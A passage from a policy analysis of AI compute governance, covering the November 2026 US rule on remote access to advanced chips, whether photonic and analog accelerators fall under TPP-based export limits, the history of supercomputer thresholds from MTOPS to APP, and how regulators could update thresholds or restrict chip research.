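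The rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centers outside the United States that give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. An exporter that knows the chips are meant for such a data center needs a license, and officials decide each application individually. If a data center takes on such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a license too. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days to get one.

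"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. A cluster that size is small by current standards and, at 40% of peak speed, would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The limit covers the combined total of data centers that work together over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among several sites. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up sites.

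The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, so a data center has to know what its customers are doing as well as who they are. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files reports.

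### Whether the rule would reach a photonic or analog chip

Although the rule is about access, it applies only to hardware already on the US control list. The central category is 3A090. As worded in February 2025, it covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" and a high enough total processing performance (TPP), according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). TPP is calculated from the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, and the bit length of the longest number being multiplied, and is added up across all the processing units on the chip. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is covered regardless of its size, while one that scores between 1,600 and 4,800 is covered only if its score is high for its area.

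The category lists in-memory processors and neural processors as examples, so an analog in-memory chip with some digital logic probably qualifies. A photonic accelerator is harder to classify. If its light-based multiplier shares a chip with a digital processor, the chip meets the requirement for a digital unit, and the formula would seem to count the multiplier's work as well. If the multiplier is on a separate chip without digital processing, a lawyer could argue that the category doesn't cover that chip, though the bureau could read its wording more broadly.

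The score is uncertain for analog hardware. A photonic chip that performed 1,000 trillion operations a second would score 5,000 if officials treated its inputs as 5-bit numbers, but 3,000 if they treated them as 3-bit numbers. Only the first score is above the 4,800 threshold. Below that threshold, officials also have to divide the score by the chip's area, counting only logic made with modern three-dimensional transistors. A chip made entirely with an old process has no such area, so they would have to divide by zero.

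Existing photonic chips are too slow to qualify. Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, for a score of about 1,050. Sixty thousand of these processors would draw just under 5 megawatts and have a combined score of 63 million, five times the limit for remote access. But none of them would count toward that limit, because each scores less than 1,600. Designers of novel hardware could therefore avoid the limit by using many small chips, as long as they could connect them well enough.

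Older parts of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (August 2026 version) restrict "optical computers" and "neural computers" on national security grounds, with no minimum speed. The definition of an optical computer requires logic elements based on "directly coupled optical devices", which may exclude machines that convert light into electrical signals between steps, as Lightmatter's does. The definition of a neural computer fits a neuromorphic chip that adjusts its own connections.

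These entries apply to the export of the machines. The November rule covers a computer, even an analog one, only if it contains a chip that meets the limits in 3A090. A company might therefore need a license to ship an optical computer abroad, but not to let a Chinese customer use it remotely once it is there. A photonic server containing one H100 would fall under the rule because of that chip.

### Estimates of the rule's effect

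*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, compares the computing capacity installed in the United States with the capacity available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It considers two policies. Under a "transactional" policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under a strict policy, the government enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws export licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip.

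| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy combines three measures, so the figures don't show what the November rule would achieve alone. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two, partly because the administration worries about Chinese retaliation.

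The ratios are a misleading measure of the effect of Chinese production. A US lead of 17 times means that Chinese companies have about 6% as much computing capacity as the United States, and a lead of 5 times means 20%. If the US total is similar in every scenario, strict controls deprive China of capacity equal to 13% or 14% of that total, whether its own chip industry grows slowly or fast. Faster growth in Chinese production adds about the same amount back. A competitive Chinese photonic processor would have the same effect as faster growth, and limits on renting American chips could not reduce that effect.

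Cloud controls would not help with the 5-megawatt site either, because its developer owns the machines. These controls work only when a developer rents computers from a provider that can be required to report on it.

### Controls on models and developers

Model-level controls are based on what a system can do and require no knowledge of the hardware. In a capability test, evaluators give a model tasks such as finding security flaws in software. Developers use safety frameworks to set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Authorities receive incident reports when something has gone wrong.

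The US government applied export controls directly to AI models on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) describes the order as a directive to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable, and takes it as further evidence that companies need a more stable system of regulation. The government did not have to measure any computing power, because the order named the models and the company that ran them complied.

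An executive order earlier that month had called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI, for example, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it used a compute threshold to select them.

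Legal commentators disagree about what is wrong with this approach. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains the basis of a workable system and should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. If hardware changes, discretion lets officials act without first amending a definition. But it also lets them ignore a new kind of developer without breaking a rule.

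Both measures worked through companies that cooperated and kept control of their models. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose that control once they publish the weights. The Commerce Department could not have recalled Mythos if people had already been running it on their own machines.

### Triggers based on money

Legislators have usually used operation counts to decide which developers have duties. The export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government never enforced it, and the November rule abolished it. The strictest duties in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or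 begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A trigger based on revenue alone would work with any hardware, but it would miss a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell. The developer in the test case could easily be such a start-up.

Spending is a better guide to what a developer is attempting, but the amount depends heavily on which costs are counted. If the 5-megawatt site used GPUs, it would hold about 4,000 of them, which would cost $120 million at $30,000 each. A 100-day training run would use only 7% of their four-year life, so the run would cost around $9 million, including electricity. A $100 million trigger would therefore apply to this developer if the law counted the purchase price of the hardware, but not if it counted the cost of the run.

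California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have avoided that problem by calculating training costs from the market price of cloud computing. But hardware that nobody rents out has no such price. A spending threshold would also stop covering a given model once better hardware made it cheap enough to train.

### What would notice the 5-megawatt site

| Control | Would it notice without the developer's help? | What it would still need |
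|---|---|---|
| Utility records and permits | Yes, but only as a large user of power | A reason to ask what the power is for |
| Register of computing sites | No, but a missing entry could raise suspicion | An honest declaration, or a comparison with utility records |
| Inspection | No | A declaration or a tip, and a legal right to enter |
| Cloud customer checks | No | A cloud company, which this developer doesn't use |
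| November 2026 rule | No | Listed chips and a customer from a restricted country |
| Capability tests before release | No | Access to the model |
| Capability tests after release | Yes | A release |
| Incident reports | Only if outsiders see the harm or an employee speaks up | An honest report |
| Revenue or spending trigger | Perhaps, through investors or tax records | Accounts that show what the money bought |

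The authorities would learn about a law-abiding developer in several of these ways, largely regardless of the type of chip it used. If a developer wanted to stay hidden and never released its model, the authorities would depend on its utility, builders, investors and staff for information.

### The loss of early warning

The main objection to relying on model-level rules is that they take effect too late. If chips go into service about three months after their sale and training then takes 100 days, a regulator who tracks chip sales has about six months' notice before the model exists. The voluntary framework gives the government at most 30 days, after the model is finished. Someone could steal the weights before then, or the developer could use the model internally without releasing it.

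Defenders of model-level rules can answer that the duties can apply before a model is finished. A law could require developers, whatever hardware they use, to give notice before a large training run and to test the model at intervals during it. It could also protect employees who report a run that their company has concealed. Hardware records give early warning but little information about the danger, since the same chips could train a chatbot, run a weather model or recommend videos.

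Notices and interim tests work well for developers who obey the law. They work less well for those who don't, because the developer supplies them, whereas a chipmaker's sales records come from someone with less reason to hide the project. In the test case, though, the hardware gives no early warning either until governments start to track the new chips, so before then they lose no warning by relying on model-level rules.

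## Updating compute rules as hardware changes

Any limit on computing speed goes out of date as computers improve, and new hardware can make the unit of measurement obsolete too. The US government restricted exports of fast computers in the 1990s, repeatedly raised the speed limit as ordinary processors caught up, and replaced the unit in 2006.

### The supercomputer limit

The old measure, composite theoretical performance, rated a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). American companies needed a license to sell computers above a certain score to countries such as China and Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress, trace how the limit for civilian buyers changed:

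| Date of decision | Limit (MTOPS) | Times the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. From 1996 to August 2000, military buyers faced a lower limit, which started at 2,000 MTOPS.

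The 1996 revision drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense. The study argued that a workable limit has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of computers that are already too common, too small or too widely resold to control. The upper bound is the speed an adversary needs for military work worth preventing. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, no useful limit exists.

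In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military applications, mostly research and development, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included battlefield surveillance, began at about 10,000. A limit of 7,000 fitted those figures, but they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put both groups of applications beyond the reach of export controls.

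The GAO, Congress's audit agency, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and had not examined what countries such as China could do with them. It also found that such countries could not easily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

The study's forecast nevertheless proved too low. By May 1999, engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Goodman and colleagues had given clusters little attention but had recommended further study. A cluster was harder to use than a single supercomputer with the same score, but a limit on individual machines could not stop anyone from buying hundreds of smaller ones.

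By 2000, officials were basing the limit on what companies were about to sell. Manufacturers expected to offer an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, so the government set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched a popular server design with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

These increases spared companies from seeking licenses for ordinary products, and the number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. But the government also gave up control over whatever the newly exempt machines could do. It knew of 172 military applications that ran on computers up to the August 2000 limit, but the President's report to Congress discussed only 22 of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also called for more thorough analysis of the next increase.

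The 1996 change also left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. Seventeen computers then reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. Congress responded to such cases by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling fast computers to countries of concern, and by requiring the President to justify each new limit.

### A new unit in 2006

Changing the unit took much longer than changing the number. Goodman and colleagues warned in 1995 that MTOPS was becoming a poor way to decide which computers to control. In 2000, GAO called the measure outdated and urged the Commerce Department to convene an expert panel. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the issue, but gave GAO no evidence of it. The panel did not meet until 2004.

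Officials moved quickly once they had a replacement unit. The United States and Japan proposed it in 2005, and the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, adopted it that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the change into effect in the United States on April 24, 2006. The U.S. government took more than ten years after the 1995 study to change the unit, though it had changed the threshold seven times between 1992 and 2002.

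The new measure was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here *R* is a processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations a second. *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75.

The formula was easier to calculate and ranked supercomputers more sensibly, but it largely stopped accounting for clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives examples that use the same AMD processor core, which scores 0.00156. A Cray supercomputer with 4,096 of these cores and Cray's own network scores 6.4, more than eight times the limit. The same 4,096 cores in four-core servers connected by Ethernet would score only 0.00624, because the formula counts only the fastest server, no matter how many are connected.

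The bureau did this because China already had clusters on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and American controls could do little about them. Special networks like Cray's were still rare enough to restrict. But buyers who could make do with Ethernet no longer faced any limit on cluster size.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document how they had chosen the threshold of 0.75. Under that threshold, 28 of 29 computers that the government had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license. The Defense Department replied that computers changed too fast for a complete list of their military uses to be practical.

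The new measure also left out the kind of arithmetic that AI would later depend on. The bureau saw no security benefit in counting operations on short numbers, which even cheap processors could perform. Most AI chips now get their speed from 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Hardware that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, such as Lightmatter's photonic processor, would have an APP of zero, however fast it is.

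Even changing a single number can cause errors if other rules refer to it. One passage in the export regulations still mentioned 500 MTOPS after the threshold had been raised several times, because officials had repeatedly overlooked it. Replacing total processing performance (TPP), the current measure for AI chips, would similarly affect every law and license that relies on the categories TPP defines.

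### Who can change today's rules

The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations through a delegated act, a regulation that updates details of a law. Under the version adopted in 2024, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

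It is less clear whether the Commission could replace floating-point operations as the unit. The act defines floating-point numbers in digital terms, so a developer could argue that an analog multiplication does not count, and the Commission cannot rewrite that definition through a delegated act. But if the Commission knows about a particular model, it can designate it as a systemic risk even below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of parameters, its abilities and its number of users.

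Only California's legislature can change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year and recommend changes. The legislature could then change the threshold's unit as well as its number. Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so a change recommended in the first review would probably not apply before 2028.

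The Bureau of Industry and Security has the most freedom. It can change its chip controls without first asking for public comment, and it can impose a license requirement on one company by letter. It has used these powers to change what it measures:

- In October 2022, its limit combined a chip's speed with the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower links.
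- In October 2023, the bureau dropped the link criterion and adopted TPP and a measure of performance for a chip's area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says it also tried to avoid undercutting American technology leadership.
- In April 2025, the government required a license for the H20, which complied with those limits.
- In January 2026, the bureau began to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*.

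The November 2026 rule on remote access then extended the controls from shipments to computing services.

The H20 shows why the unit used in a compute rule matters. Its TPP is about 2,400, compared with 16,000 for an H100, but IFP's *The H20 Problem* calculates that it is 20% faster than an H100 at inference. Inference speed often depends on how quickly a chip can read a model's weights from memory, which TPP does not measure.

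| Rule | Who can change it | Likely speed | Can the unit change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Drafting time plus 3 to 6 months | Partly, through added indicators |
| California threshold | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Usually a year or more | Yes |
| US chip controls | Bureau of Industry and Security | Days for a letter, months for a rule | Yes |

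The bureau is free to tighten controls quickly, which would be a great advantage if a new kind of chip appeared suddenly, but it can also loosen them just as quickly.

### What happens when a limit stays the same

If the speed of the best chips doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years an unchanged export limit is stricter, relative to those chips, by a factor of

2^(t/d)

If chips double in speed every two years and the government leaves a limit unchanged for four, the limit becomes four times as strict. For example, a limit of 4,800 TPP is 30% of an H100's score. If the best chip four years later scored 64,000, the same limit would be 7.5% of its score, and many ordinary products would need licenses.

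A fixed threshold for training compute can become both too strict and too lax. At the current rate of improvement in performance per dollar, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about a fifth as much after four years. Many more developers would then cross the threshold, including some with models far behind the frontier. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year over the same period, a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with only about 1.2 × 10²³, well below the threshold.

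Regulators should therefore raise the compute threshold, as Erben and colleagues suggest, if the rule is meant to cover only the leading developers, but lower it if the rule is meant to keep everyone below a particular level of capability.

An automatic formula would avoid some of the delay. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* discusses a performance-based sliding scale for chip exports. A government could, for instance, always set the limit at 30% of the best available chip's score. That would preserve the country's lead, but foreign buyers would get better chips every year. The formula would fail if the best chip were a photonic processor that officials did not know how to score.

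### Watching for a hardware shift

Several groups have proposed that governments look further ahead. Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every 12 months, using a reproducible method. They noted that officials tended to postpone reviews until industry pressure built up. IFP, an American think tank, wants a government technical team, ideally at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to forecast AI threats and help shape the controls. Asia Society suggests a standing technical advisory process and regular updates to the thresholds.

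A yearly review of compute rules is enough when hardware improves steadily. Chips that become 40% more efficient each year won't change much between reviews, but a new type of chip might improve on GPUs tenfold at once. Regulators would therefore also need trigger points, which are events that immediately start a review or a rule change.

One way to choose thresholds is to use the "enforcement breaking point" from Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, which is the level of compute at which a particular control stops working. For example, satellite searches seem to become unreliable below about 10 megawatts. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days takes about 31 megawatts on H100s, so it could escape such a search on a system roughly three times as efficient. Ordinary efficiency gains of 40% a year would reach that level in about three and a half years, even without novel hardware.

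The following triggers are illustrative, but outsiders or regulators could observe all of them:

| Indicator | Possible trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Training on novel hardware | A 10-billion-parameter language model matches one trained on GPUs | Adopt a performance score for the hardware and record its buyers |
| Energy for a complete training run | A tenfold saving over current GPUs | Lower the size at which computing sites must register |
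| Chip production | An order for several thousand wafers of photonic or in-memory processors | Require the factory to report the customer |
| Commercial use | A cloud company offers the equivalent of 1,000 H100s for rent | Extend customer checks to the new hardware |
| New suppliers | Volume production in a country outside existing agreements | Open talks with that country's government |

The first trigger would come well before anyone trained a frontier model. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold. A training run of that size on analog or photonic chips would also settle the main open question about them.

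To decide when compute rules need updating, a government laboratory could test new hardware on a standard model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did something similar in February 2000, when it confirmed the performance of the computer clusters that had overtaken the MTOPS limit. Relying on press releases would give regulators constant false alarms, since researchers have already announced photonic chips that are a hundred or several thousand times as fast as GPUs on selected tasks.

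One office has to be responsible for acting on the results. Otherwise each agency may leave the job to another, as happened when the United States licensed laser enrichment without assessing its proliferation risk. The Commerce Department already has an advisory committee on computer technology, which developed the APP formula. Its members from industry understand the hardware, but some work for companies whose products the rules restrict, so it would be safer for officials without a commercial interest to make the final decision.

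Regulators could save the most time by preparing in advance. They could agree now on how to score an analog chip, perhaps by how fast it trains a standard model, and draft the necessary amendments. If the Commission spent six months drafting a delegated act and the objection period lasted another three to six, the process would take 9 to 12 months. A developer could install new chips and finish a 100-day training run in about six months. To finish before the training run does, the Commission would have to start before the first large sale, for instance when a test model succeeded.

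### Restricting research

The strictest option is to slow the research that makes the rules obsolete. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would restrict research on AI methods as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Barnett, who bases his analysis on the same draft, gives general AI capabilities and distributed training as examples of research to restrict, but does not mention chip design.

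If the draft's 28-nanometer definition of AI chips also applies to the research limits, a team could develop a photonic processor to be made in an older factory without breaking those limits. Scher and colleagues could close this gap by defining the restricted chips by what they can do.

Proponents of such limits argue that a fixed compute threshold cannot last without them. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. They could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He notes that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a secret program might struggle to recruit them without anyone noticing.

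But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and governments might refuse to open classified programs to foreign inspectors. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing people would achieve much less. Barnett discusses these problems mainly in relation to research on AI methods, but they also apply to chip design.

Hardware research is easier to control than algorithm research because a new chip eventually has to go through a factory, while a new algorithm can spread as a computer file. Governments could leave theory and small experiments alone and require approval only for large prototypes or production orders. For example, Nokia's photonic chip with 24 weights would not need approval, but an order for thousands of wafers would. This would be much less intrusive than monitoring individual scientists, though it would fail if a government supported a secret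 factory.

A broader ban would sacrifice large benefits. More efficient chips reduce the electricity that data centers, phones and medical devices use, and photonic research also improves telecommunications. Companies such as Lightmatter work on both optical links and optical processors, so officials would find it hard to stop one without slowing the other. China, which is investing in photonic computing, would have little reason to accept such limits unless it shared the treaty's aim of stopping dangerous AI development.

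A treaty ban would also come too late to keep some of the knowledge secret, because Lightmatter and Lightelligence have already published papers on it.
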